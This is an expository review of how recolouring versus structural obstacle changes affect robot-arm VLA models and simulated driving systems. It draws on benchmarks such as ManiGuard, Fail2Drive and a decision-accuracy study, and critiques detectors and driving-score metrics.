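| Diffusion models | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | Wrong or missing objects, unreliable labels |
| Staging real objects | High | Medium | High | Few scenes, with the object alone on the road |
| Mining driving logs | Very high | Very low | High | The search method decides what counts as strange |

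## Why can changing an obstacle's colour or shape understate real change?

A simple obstacle change, such as painting a box blue, alters an object's colour, texture or shape but leaves the scene, the layout and the required action unchanged. Pushing the box into the robot's path is a structural change, which alters the layout, the free space or the behaviour of others and may make a different action correct. A robot can therefore pass a test that only changes the box's colour and still hit the box when someone moves it.

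Researchers still widely use simple changes. *PF-RL* (September 2026) tests a robot on tasks such as folding clothes and stacking plates, then swaps the objects for others of the same kind, or changes the background or lighting, while keeping the task the same. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 kinds of test change for robot arms, 11 of them visual, including changes to the colour and texture of the object the robot handles. It defines visual changes as those that leave the command and physical configuration unchanged. *VO-DP* (2025) trains a robot on orange cubes and tests it on blue, green and yellow ones, with strong results on yellow, the colour closest to orange. In *DUET* (2026), Zhao, Ge and colleagues replaced a white box with a black foam one, recoloured another box and covered a whiteboard in black. They present these trials as illustrations, not as a measurement of generalisation.

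Most of these tests recolour the object the robot must pick up, and few recolour an obstacle. The argument below applies to both, but there is less evidence about obstacles.

### Was colour the mildest change?

Two studies of vision-language-action (VLA) models compare a colour change with other changes, so we can check whether the colour change affects the models less. VLA models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements.

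Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 200 simulated household tasks in six families for *ManiGuard*. In one family, the robot must lift an object such as a teacup out of crowded tableware without knocking anything over. In another, it must close a jar before carrying it. Each task has a familiar version and four variants that each change one factor. The tests are paired, so the two runs being compared start from the same situation and differ only in that factor.

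The colour variant repaints the object that the task is about and leaves its shape, mass and friction unchanged. A program goes through a palette of red, orange, yellow, green, cyan and magenta in order of task number, skipping any colour less than 0.35 from the object's average colour in RGB space. If each of the three colour channels runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, so the rule excludes only fairly close matches. Before repainting, the program lightens dark surfaces so that the new colour shows.

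The other variants reword the instruction ("pick up" becomes "lift"), move the objects on the table, or put the same tabletop in a different room. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four VLA models on their own demonstrations and ran each model 600 times per condition. Their main score is safe success, the share of runs that complete the task without breaking a safety rule. Adding up their outcome counts over the six families gives these percentages:

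| Model | Familiar | Recoloured object | Reworded instruction | Moved objects | New room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 27.0 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| π0.5 | 29.8 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 26.3 | 21.8 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| SmolVLA | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Recolouring was not the mildest change for any of the four models. For π0, it missed being the mildest by one run out of 600, which is not a meaningful difference. For π0.5, however, it lowered the score by 6.2 percentage points, more than moving the objects did. If the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference between two of π0.5's scores would be about 2.5 points, so the 6.2-point drop is probably real, but most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

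The results depend heavily on the size of each change, which the totals don't show. In Peng and colleagues' example task for the tableware family, the objects move by only about 2.5 cm. In that family, π0.5's safe successes rose from 132 to 138 out of 165 when the objects moved, and fell to 107 when the target was recoloured. In the example task for the jar family, the objects move by about 28 cm. In that family, π0.5's safe successes fell from 21 out of 78 to none when the objects moved, and to 13 when the jar changed colour. π0's fell from 11 to none when the objects moved, but rose to 17 when the jar was recoloured. A tester who had moved the tableware as far as the jars might well have found that moving objects was much worse than recolouring them.

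The ranking also depends on the measure. Recolouring increased π0.5's rate of safety violations the least, from 17.5% of familiar runs to 19.5% of recoloured ones, compared with 20.0% to 21.5% under the other changes. But Peng and colleagues warn that a model can lower its violation rate by not touching anything, so they prefer to measure safe success.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, worked with a real robot arm. They trained π0 on 68 to 80 demonstrations of each of four tasks and then tested it 20 times per condition. These are the successes without the paper's own add-on for steering the arm:

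| Task | Familiar | Colour | Object | Background | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 17 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Move a lid to a platter | 20 | 17 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Put a pen in a holder | 16 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 11 |
| Stack two rolls of tape | 18 | 16 | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Total out of 80 | 71 | 59 | 48 | 36 | 34 |

Xu and colleagues tested colour by changing the carrot's plate from green to blue and using a grey lid, a pink pen and a grey roll of tape. They tested position by moving the carrot about 15 cm and the other objects up to 5 cm, and background by changing the table from white to black.

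Colour was the mildest change overall here, but the object column mixes very different changes. A sausage replaced the carrot, a thinner pen replaced the original, and a roll of another shape and texture replaced the tape. In the lid task, the lid stayed the same, but a black cup stood on the platter, with an added instruction to avoid it. The cup takes away free space, so it is a structural change, and it cut successes from 20 to 5. Without the lid task, the object changes led to 43 successes out of 60 and the colour changes to 42, so the cup accounts for the whole difference between the two columns.

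The background test was also a colour change. Making the table black changed neither the objects nor the movements the arm should make, yet it hurt performance nearly as much as moving the objects did. So these results support the claim that recolouring the object itself usually had a mild effect on this model, but not that colour changes are harmless in general.

### The argument in steps

Simple changes can understate real change partly because the tester chooses one factor and how far to change it. A real scene can differ from the training data in lighting, layout, clutter, materials, camera position and much else, but the test measures the loss in performance from only one of these changes at one strength. A palette of six bright colours, for example, does not include a layer of dust or a half-torn label. The same limit applies to moving a jar, since the tester also has to choose how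 far.

The next step is specific to simple changes, and I think carries most of the weight. Let $x$ be the original scene, $x'$ the changed one, and $A(x)$ the set of actions that are correct in scene $x$. For a simple change,

$$A(x') = A(x).$$

A model can therefore pass the test by ignoring the change. If the objects always stand in the same places, a robot could even get a perfect score on a recolouring test by replaying a recorded movement without using its cameras. The same robot would fail whenever a structural change made the recorded movement wrong.

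Xu and colleagues describe a "Memory Trap" in VLA models, in which the arm goes to where the object stood during training even though the object has moved. In the carrot task, π0 succeeded in 17 of 20 trials at the original position. When they moved the carrot 10 cm along one of the table's two axes, π0 succeeded 3 or 4 times, and at 15 cm once or not at all. A test that recoloured the carrot without moving it could not have revealed this failure.

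*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has evidence that its model's difficulty with moved objects goes beyond finding them. In one test, an oracle correctly marked the targets' new positions, and performance still dropped. The paper concludes that the component that produces the movements has trouble adapting to object placements outside its training data. The model's advantage over its rivals was concentrated in tests that change a scene's appearance but not its geometry. Similarly, the model in *GLaD* (2025) succeeded in 81% of runs on one set of simulated tasks after the objects changed colour, texture or size, against 62% for an older model, but both models coped poorly when objects moved. A benchmark that changed only appearance would have shown the 19-point gain but not the weakness that the two models share.

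Developers can also train for simple changes with little effort. Because the correct movement stays the same, they can recolour the training images and keep the old demonstrations. If the tester publishes the palette, they can even use the same six colours, much as a developer can imitate the pasting procedure of an anomaly benchmark. A moved jar is harder to cover because it usually requires new demonstrations, or at least newly planned movements. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) may provide an example of a colour test that has become easy. It randomised the target object's appearance but kept its geometry fixed, and the change posed no particular challenge for either of the two models tested, a result the paper calls somewhat expected.

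Finally, real changes tend to come in combination. Roadworks bring orange cones, but they also narrow the lane, cover the old markings and make other drivers brake. Suppose someone wanted to predict from Xu and colleagues' totals what would happen if the colour, the table and the positions all changed at once. The arm kept 83% of its familiar successes under the colour change, 51% under the table change and 48% under the position change. If these losses multiplied, about 14 of 80 trials would succeed:

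$$71 \times 0.83 \times 0.51 \times 0.48 \approx 14.$$

The true number could be higher if the same trials fail for several reasons, or lower if the changes make each other worse. Xu and colleagues varied these factors separately, so only a test that combines them can show which is the case.

### Behaviour and alarms go wrong differently

A colour test can mislead in one way about behaviour and in another about alarms.

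Tests that change only colour can understate how much a robot's performance degrades in unfamiliar conditions. This loss in performance between the familiar and changed versions of a test is called the generalisation gap. In the real-robot trials, the gap was 12 successes out of 80 for changed colours and 37 for moved objects, so using the colour result to estimate the effect of moving objects would badly underestimate it. In ManiGuard, the same method would sometimes have overestimated the effect, since recolouring reduced π0.5's performance more than moving the objects did.

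Simple obstacle changes can make an OOD detector's alarms look more reliable than they are. Any detector that responds to appearance should easily notice a strong recolouring. ManiGuard's minimum colour distance is useful because it guarantees that the test differs from the training data, but a detector test with the same rule would leave out the subtle cases. The detector would get a high score, but that score would be weak evidence of how well it detects changes that are harder to see.

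Such a test also rewards unnecessary alarms. If the robot handles a magenta teacup as well as a white one, it doesn't need to raise an alarm, but a benchmark that labels every recoloured cup as unfamiliar counts that alarm as a success.

### An invented example with two features

A made-up detector shows how both problems can arise from the same score. Suppose a delivery vehicle drives through corridors and its detector looks at just two numbers, the hue $h$ of the nearest obstacle and the width $w$ of the corridor. In the training data, hue has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some arbitrary scale. Width has a mean of 3.5 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The detector is a simple case of the Mahalanobis method, with one class and two independent Gaussians, and its score is the squared distance from the mean:

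$$d^2 = \left(\frac{h - 0}{1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{w - 3.5}{0.4}\right)^2$$

The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 9.21. If familiar scenes follow these two distributions, 1% of them will score higher than that and cause false alarms. The vehicle needs a corridor at least 2.8 m wide.

| Scene | Hue | Width | $d^2$ | Alarm? | Can the vehicle pass? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
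| Typical corridor | 0 | 3.5 m | 0 | No | Yes |
| Harmless recolouring | 6 | 3.5 m | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow corridor | 0 | 2.7 m | 4 | No | No |
| Both changes | 6 | 2.7 m | 40 | Yes | No |

The recoloured obstacle is six standard deviations from the mean, so the detector flags it, although the vehicle can drive past as usual. The narrow corridor is only two standard deviations from the mean, so the detector does not flag it, and the vehicle gets stuck or scrapes the wall.

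On a benchmark of recolourings like this one, the detector would catch every changed scene with a false alarm rate of 1%. On a benchmark of 2.7 m corridors with ordinary variation in hue, it would catch about 2% of the scenes, those where the obstacle happens to have an unusual colour.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help much. A corridor of exactly 2.8 m scores 3.06, so the threshold would have to fall to 3.06 to catch every narrower corridor. The detector would then flag about 22% of familiar scenes, although only 4% of them are too narrow for the vehicle.

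In the last row of the table, the detector correctly flags the scene with both changes, but the colour accounts for 36 of the 40 points. Suppose the engineers want fewer alarms about harmless colours, so they add varied colours to the training data until the standard deviation of hue is 6. The harmless recolouring then scores 1 and no longer raises an alarm. But the scene with both changes scores only 5, and the detector misses it.

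An easy fix in this example is to measure the width and stop if it is less than 2.8 m. A real vehicle with a lidar sensor may well do that without any OOD detector. The fix works because the engineers know beforehand which quantity matters and where the limit lies. The numbers above show only that a scene's rarity can be no guide at all to its danger. They don't estimate how often this problem occurs, because real detectors use many learned features, which are neither independent nor Gaussian.

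### What simple changes are good for

Recolouring tests are worth running despite these criticisms, because they have advantages that more realistic tests lack.

A simple change isolates a cause. If a model does worse in a new room, the reason could be the light, the background or the table, but if it does clearly worse over enough runs when only the object's colour has changed, colour is the reason. Scoring is also clear because the correct action stays the same, so the tester can keep the same definition of success, and any real drop in performance is a fault of the system. After a structural change, the tester has to decide what the robot should have done, and it may not be obvious whether stopping counts as a failure. Simple changes are also cheap and easy to make. In a simulator, the tester only has to repaint a surface, and Xu and colleagues needed little more than a grey roll of tape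 and a pink pen.

Simple changes also expose models that rely on colour when they shouldn't. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) tested several models with a single object on a table and an instruction that named it. Putting coloured papers under the object typically lowered the models' scores by 10 to 15 percentage points, and π0.5's score fell to nearly zero. A patterned backdrop further away lowered π0.5's score sharply but affected the other models only mildly. In *Mask World Model* (2026), a robot that predicts what will happen next succeeded less often after a colour change (42.5%) than after a lighting change (56.3%). A robot that can't cope with a sheet of coloured paper is not ready for roadworks or a busy kitchen, but coping with one is much weaker evidence that it is ready.

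*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives the best example of what careful simple changes can reveal. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's controller proposes and substitutes another if it predicts that the action would break a safety rule. This one is "latent" because it works on a neural network's internal representation of the scene, computed here from the camera images, the written rule and the robot's own position. In one task, the robot stacks three coloured blocks, and the rule names the block to grasp next. The controller always reaches for the nearest block, and the experimenters arrange the scene so that this is the wrong one, so the robot never gets the order right unless the filter steps in.

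Tabbara and colleagues then changed two of the blocks in several ways to test whether the filter used colour or shape. The table gives the share of runs in which every block the robot grasped was the correct one.

| Blocks in the test | Correct order |
| --- | --- |
| Cubes in the training colours | 80% |
| Cubes in new colours | 82% |
| Cylinders in new colours | 72% |
| Cylinders in new colours, but the rule still says "cube" | 64% |
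| A cylinder and a cube of the same colour | 62% |

Changing only the colours did not affect the order. Results were worse when the shapes changed too, but we can't tell from that comparison which cue the filter had been using. The last two rows test the cues separately. When the rule gives the wrong shape, "cube", the filter must be using the colour word. When both objects have the same colour, only the shape can distinguish them. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both cues.

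I think the evidence for shape is rather weak. Only two blocks are candidates for the first grasp, so a filter that guessed might get about half of the runs right. The paper's main comparison uses 50 scenes per task, which gives a result of 62% a standard error of about 7 points. The drop from 82% to 72% could also be due to chance. The design is still good, because a realistic test that changed the blocks, the table and the lighting together could not have distinguished the cues, and more runs would make it conclusive.

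The same experiments also show that recolouring can do more harm in a harder task, so one should not generalise from a single colour test. With three blocks, the robot chose the right blocks just as often after the recolouring, but it completed the whole stack in 42% of runs, down from 52%. With four blocks, new colours cut the share of correct orders from 64% to 44%.

In another task, the robot had to carry a block past an obstacle named in the rule. When Tabbara and colleagues kept the scene layout but replaced the familiar obstacles, such as a milk box and a wine bottle, with new ones, such as a moka pot, the collision rate rose from 26% to 52%. This is much worse than the three-block colour result, but the new obstacles differ in colour, shape and name, so the cause is unclear.

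### When the criticism fails

The claim that simple changes understate real change is about typical cases, and it fails when the system depends heavily on appearance, as with π0.5 and the coloured papers. Recolouring may then be as harmful as anything the robot will meet in use.

Colour sometimes carries meaning, so changing it can change the correct action, as when a traffic light turns from green to red. This can also happen by accident in a robot test. One instruction in the trials by Xu and colleagues is to stack the brown tape on top of the grey tape, and their colour change replaces the brown roll with a grey one. If the instruction stays the same, it describes an object that isn't there, and the robot has to guess which grey roll goes on top. The trial then tests language as well as colour. Under the definition used here, a recolouring that changes the required action is not a simple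 change.

Shape changes need even more care, because shape affects what the robot can physically do. A thinner pen requires a different insertion movement, and a mug without a handle requires a different grasp. Changing the material can also alter an object's weight or how much it slips. Shape also affects clearance. Suppose an obstacle in the invented corridor leaves a gap of 2.9 m, and the tester replaces it with one that is 20 cm wider. The gap is now 2.7 m and the vehicle no longer fits. By changing only an object's shape, the tester has made a structural change, possibly without noticing. But physical differences don't always do harm. With the thinner pen, π0 succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, one fewer than with the original.

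Changing an obstacle's surface can also affect whether sensors detect it. Painting a box the same grey as the road may hide it from a camera. A very dark surface may reflect too little laser light for a lidar sensor to detect, and a mirror or sheet of glass may reflect the light away from the sensor. The robot should still avoid the box, but it no longer has the information it needs to do so. Such recolouring can be among the hardest tests, but aSet of only bright colours would exclude it.

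Sometimes the real change is just a change of colour. If a warehouse replaces its blue bins with green bins of the same model, a recolouring test closely matches what the robots will face.

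## Which changes to an obstacle make driving systems fail?

Replacing one obstacle with another has sometimes caused severe failures in simulated driving, which provides the best evidence about obstacles, as opposed to objects that a robot arm picks up.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The test is closed-loop, so the car's actions, such as a late swerve, affect what it sees afterwards. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic settings. The familiar route contains either a standard CARLA situation, of the kind developers use for training, or no special situation. The other route adds one change. The routes average 219 metres, short enough that each failure has one likely cause, and all of them are in Town 13, a simulated map of 100 square kilometres.

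The changes come in 17 classes, which fall into four categories:

| Category | Correct response | Changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed appearance, braking needed | Slow down or stop | Altered stop signs; a braking car without brake lights; an ordinary car that takes the right of way, instead of an emergency vehicle; animals instead of pedestrians; a pedestrian who steps out from behind a new kind of object |
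| Unfamiliar obstacle, steering needed | Drive around it | Cars parked at odd angles; construction sites with parts removed or replaced; custom obstacles |
| New behaviour | Stop and wait, or follow slowly | A pedestrian crossing at a construction site; pedestrians walking in the lane; a fully blocked road; a wall with a printed picture |
| Robustness | Carry on as normal | Construction beside the road; construction in the opposite lane; a printed child or red light; objects that leave room to pass; a crowd on the pavement |

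### Seven models on 100 pairs

CARLA benchmarks usually report a driving score (DS):

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{RC}_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

Here $\text{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the factors as 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. The success rate (SR) is the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction. Gerstenecker and colleagues combine DS and SR in a harmonic mean, $\text{HM} = 2 \cdot \text{DS} \cdot \text{SR} / (\text{DS} + \text{SR})$, which is low if either score is low.

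They tested seven learned models and a rule-based expert, a hand-written program that reads the true state of the simulator. Each result is an average over three runs of the benchmark.

| Model | Input | SR, familiar | SR, changed | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
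| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True simulator state | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their familiar scores, or about 15 percentage points. The expert's small loss shows that nearly all of the changed routes are solvable. PlanT 2.0 had the highest familiar score of the learned models and the largest fall. The simulator gives it the position of every relevant object, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

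Newer models score higher but have a similar gap. *AutoAgent0* (2026) reports that the success rate of TFv6 falls from 93.3% to 70.7%, a relative drop of 24%, and that of BridgeDrive falls from 95.0% to 75.0%, a relative drop of 21%.

### Braking, steering and waiting

Gerstenecker and colleagues compare the categories using the four models with familiar scores above 70. The table gives the relative change in each model's harmonic mean.

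| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% |
| Changed appearance, braking needed | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% |
| Unfamiliar obstacle, steering needed | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% |
| New behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% |

Performance falls by an average of 7.2% when the system must brake for an obstacle whose appearance has changed, 33.58% when it must steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and 53.6% when the obstacle behaves in a new way. The order is the same for all four models.

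The last figure needs careful interpretation because three of the four classes of new behaviour compare the changed route with an empty road. The fall therefore reflects both the difficulty of the new behaviour and the difficulty of meeting any obstacle at all. In the steering category, the familiar route has a familiar obstacle that the car must also drive around, so the two routes are more comparable.

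Relative changes can also mislead when the familiar score is very low. UniAD's harmonic mean on the steering routes rose by 84.2%, but only from about 7 to 13. This is a good reason to leave the weaker models out of the comparison.

### Stop signs, new obstacles and blocked roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested a simple obstacle change by covering part of a stop sign with textures such as snow or stickers. The car was still required to stop. Three of the four models drove as before. SimLingo still stopped at the signs, but further from the line. CARLA counted that as an infraction, so SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs.

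When animals replaced pedestrians, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted correctly to deer and zebras more often than to pigs and crocodiles. Deer and zebras have upright legs that look somewhat like a person's.

The custom obstacles were much harder. They are objects from CARLA's library that don't appear as obstacles in its standard situations, and the car has to drive around them. The harmonic mean on these routes was 22.78 for TransFuser++, 11.90 for SimLingo, 11.73 for PlanT 2.0 and 11.44 for HiP-AD. In one TransFuser++ failure, the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar data, but the model didn't mark it as an object. So changing the type of obstacle can make a route much harder, even when the car still has to steer around it.

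Removing parts of a construction site had equally severe effects. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to 0 and SimLingo's fell from 75.74 to 56.12. Removing only the cones reduced PlanT 2.0's score from 100 to 0. The site still blocked the lane in both cases, so the correct manoeuvre had not changed. The models had apparently learned to change lanes when they detected a particular part of the site.

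A fully blocked road is a structural change because the car can't drive around the obstacle. Trucks, vans or hay bales close both lanes, and the car should wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. CARLA's standard situations contain only obstacles that a car can pass. PlanT 2.0 scored 69.5% lower on blocked roads than in familiar situations, and TransFuser++ scored 26.7% lower. In one recorded collision, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

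Gerstenecker and colleagues also put a wall across the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. When pedestrians walked in the lane, SimLingo had collisions in 87% of runs. Its text descriptions of the scene often included a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

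Two later systems add software around an existing driving model. *AutoAgent0* describes one that checks each planned path against a separate object detector and, if the path fails, uses a vision-language model to choose another manoeuvre. This system raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the changed routes from 75.0% to 85.3%. Obstacles that the car must steer around remain the main unsolved case. The car now often avoids hitting them but then stops, because none of its prepared manoeuvres fits through the gap.

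In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a 96.5% success rate for BridgeDrive over all familiar and changed routes. However, they had revised their software using records of runs on Fail2Drive, whose rules reserve the routes for testing. Their results from before that revision are a better measure of how the software handles new situations. In those results, it raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.2% to 80.0%.

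### Is the gap mainly structural?

Gerstenecker and colleagues describe the gap for unseen obstacles as "primarily structural" rather than due to unfamiliar textures. They reason that many of the new object models come from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so their surfaces should have a similar style and level of detail. By contrast, the objects in StreetHazards came from outside libraries.

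PlanT 2.0 provides a stronger argument, because texture can't explain its failures. It has no camera, and its input describes each object by a box with a position, size, orientation and speed, plus a broad class such as "vehicle" or "static object". The model therefore can't detect texture or colour, yet it did about as badly on the custom obstacles as HiP-AD and SimLingo.

The input also makes controlled experiments easy, since researchers can move or delete one box and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) did this in *PlanT 2.0* with a construction site that blocked the car's lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or to the right-hand side of the car's own lane, the model still planned the same kind of detour. When they deleted the cones and left the large warning sign, it planned to drive straight on. The model had learned a fixed reaction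 to cones and made little use of where the free space was.

They also changed the car's position. At a moderate distance from the obstacle, the model planned a safe lane change. When they moved the car closer, it didn't steer more sharply, and the planned path ran into the obstacle. In another test, oncoming traffic blocked the way around, so the car should have waited. Once they had turned the car by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The expert that produced the training data pulls out only when the road is clear, so the model had learned to treat a turned car as a sign that it could go.

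These experiments examined the model's plan at a single moment. The later closed-loop tests found similar behaviour. A single mailbox on the centre line was not in PlanT 2.0's way, but the model still swerved widely around it, probably because cones often stand in that position.

The evidence is weaker for models with cameras. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute TransFuser++'s collapse at the altered construction site to its lidar, because the performance of SimLingo, which has only a camera, dropped much less. But the two models also differ in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the sensor's effect.

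The word "structural" can also mean either the shape of the obstacle or the arrangement of the scene. An oddly shaped obstacle that stands in the same place and requires the same manoeuvre is still a simple obstacle change. The custom obstacles can differ from the familiar ones in kind, number, position and orientation at once. Fail2Drive's results on them make texture an unlikely main cause, but they can't separate the effect of the object's identity from the effect of its arrangement. To separate the two, a tester has to swap only the object and keep its position fixed.

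### Fourteen objects and a vending machine

*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, November 2026) tests driving systems, or agents, on families of scenes in which one measured factor varies, such as the width of a gap. The study uses each scene's measured geometry to label it passable or blocked. Each agent normally drives each scene three times.

For each agent they estimate two curves along the measured factor $x$. Commitment is how likely the agent is to try to get through, and competence is how likely it is to do so without touching anything:

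$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr[\text{attempt} \mid x], \qquad P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid x]$$

The point where a curve crosses one half is a failure boundary. If an agent's commitment is high at widths where its competence is low, it keeps trying gaps it can't get through.

In the object test, Bulat and colleagues changed the object and kept the measured factor fixed. They placed fourteen objects, one at a time, so that each extended 0.5 m into the lane. None of the six agents in this test hit anything in 252 runs, and all six passed twelve of the objects cleanly every time, including a dog house, a trampoline, a barbecue grill and a cardboard box. TFv6 stopped in front of the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each, and in two runs BridgeDrive passed the vending machine only after the time limit.

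The vending machine caused far more trouble when Bulat and colleagues varied how far it extended into the lane, from 0.49 to 0.68 m. The expert, TFv6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo each hit it in all 36 runs. HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20 of 36. TransFuser++ stopped in 25 runs, hit the machine in 3 and passed cleanly in 8, mostly when the machine extended least into the lane.

SimLingo passed the machine cleanly in all three runs of the object test but hit it in every run of the depth test. Depth alone can't explain this, because the shallowest setting in the depth test was 0.49 m, almost the same as the 0.5 m in the object test. The obvious difference is the free space left for the simulated car, which is 1.84 m wide. The object test left about 8 m, while the depth test left 2.32 m at the deepest setting and so probably about 2.5 m at the shallowest.

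A third test supports this explanation. Bulat and colleagues put a vending machine and two waste bins up to 1.09 m into an otherwise open road. SimLingo, TransFuser++ and the expert passed cleanly in every run, although the objects extended much further into the road than in the depth test. TFv6, however, stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some where nothing extended into its lane, so it may have been reacting to the clutter.

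The object test may therefore have been too easy to reveal a difference between objects. With 8 m of free road, even a small, fairly crude correction would be enough. The results are compatible with Fail2Drive's, where driving systems needed a full manoeuvre to avoid an unfamiliar object and often didn't make one.

Two other families suggest that the kind of obstacle does matter when space is tight. One has a gap between a vending machine and a row of street barriers, and the other has a gap between two parked cars. The table gives each agent's competence boundary, which is roughly the narrowest gap it usually passes through without contact.

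| Agent | Vending machine and barriers | Two parked cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | 2.44 m | 3.38 m |
| TransFuser++ | 2.69 m | 2.79 m |
| TFv6 | 2.69 m | 2.84 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.77 m | 2.90 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.85 m | 2.51 m |

If only the width mattered, the two columns would be about the same. SimLingo manages the narrowest gap of the five with the barriers and needs the widest with the cars, while HiP-AD does the reverse. The obstacles are also arranged differently in the families. Each width has only three runs, so differences of 10 or 15 cm may not be real, but SimLingo's 94 cm difference is harder to dismiss. A good test would repeat the fourteen objects with about 2.5 m of free space.

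### Stopping when there is no way through

Competence alone would favour an agent that never stops, provided it squeezes through enough gaps. Bulat and colleagues therefore include blocked scenes and compute a decision accuracy (DA):

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\Big)$$

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. A scene counts as passable for the car if the gap is at least 2.30 m wide, which allows for the mirrors and a safety margin.

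They also applied the measure to a warehouse robot in another simulator, Isaac Sim. The robot is just under half a metre wide and runs a learned navigation model called X-Mobility. It meets a gap in its aisle, but it can also go round through the neighbouring aisle, which is always open. When two plain slabs formed the gap, the robot passed cleanly once the gap was about 0.90 m wide. With pushcarts and pallets, it needed about 2.25 m. The required width grew by more than a metre, but the arrangement of the objects had changed as well as their type.

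With stacks of cartons, the robot was cautious. It passed cleanly in 11 of 35 runs at passable gaps and stopped in all 15 runs at blocked ones, so

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{11}{35} + \frac{15}{15}\right) \approx 0.66.$$

Bulat and colleagues then trained the whole model further on demonstrations from the other two families. Afterwards, the robot passed cleanly in all 35 runs at passable gaps between the cartons, but it drove into the cartons in all 15 runs at blocked gaps. Its decision accuracy with the cartons fell to 0.50. A test with only passable gaps would have shown a large improvement without revealing that the robot no longer stopped at any blocked gap. Even decision accuracy rose when averaged over the three families, from 0.34 to 0.50, so accuracy in passable and blocked cases has to be examined separately. The robot never used the open aisle, before or after training.

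For the driving agents, the measure's stop cases also include a left turn across oncoming traffic. The measured factor is the time gap between the oncoming cars, and the agent should wait if the gap is too short. Waiting was right in 29 cases per agent. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned agents in none. Some of the agents that never waited do stop reliably when parked cars block the road. TransFuser++, for example, stopped in all 12 of its runs at blocked gaps between parked cars.

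The expert had the highest overall decision accuracy, 0.74, and TFv6 was the best learned agent with 0.60. SimLingo got 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26, both well below the score of an agent that never moves. The labels depend partly on the chosen safety margins. When Bulat and colleagues varied these margins, the top two and bottom two agents kept their ranks, but the order of the others changed.

### How a collision can raise the driving score

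BridgeDrive had the lowest decision accuracy of the driving agents, but its driving score of 71.8 was close to TFv6's 75.5. This can happen because the driving score is progress multiplied by penalties. Suppose a permanent blockage lies 39% of the way along a route. A car that stops there gets a score of 39. A car that pushes through, hits one vehicle and finishes the route gets $100 \times 0.60 = 60$. A second collision would lower its score to 36, which is less than the stopped car's score.

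The results at the blocked gaps between parked cars follow this pattern. Each agent made 12 runs:

| Agent | Runs that stopped | Runs with contact | Mean driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| TFv6 | 12 | 0 | 39.1 |
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| BridgeDrive | 0 | 12 | 36.1 |

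SimLingo and BridgeDrive both hit a parked car in every run, but SimLingo got the highest score and BridgeDrive got the lowest, so the score doesn't consistently reward stopping or driving on. The 2025 study of PlanT 2.0 reports that the model often keeps accelerating after a crash because its training data contains no crashes. This can improve its score by getting the car back onto its route.

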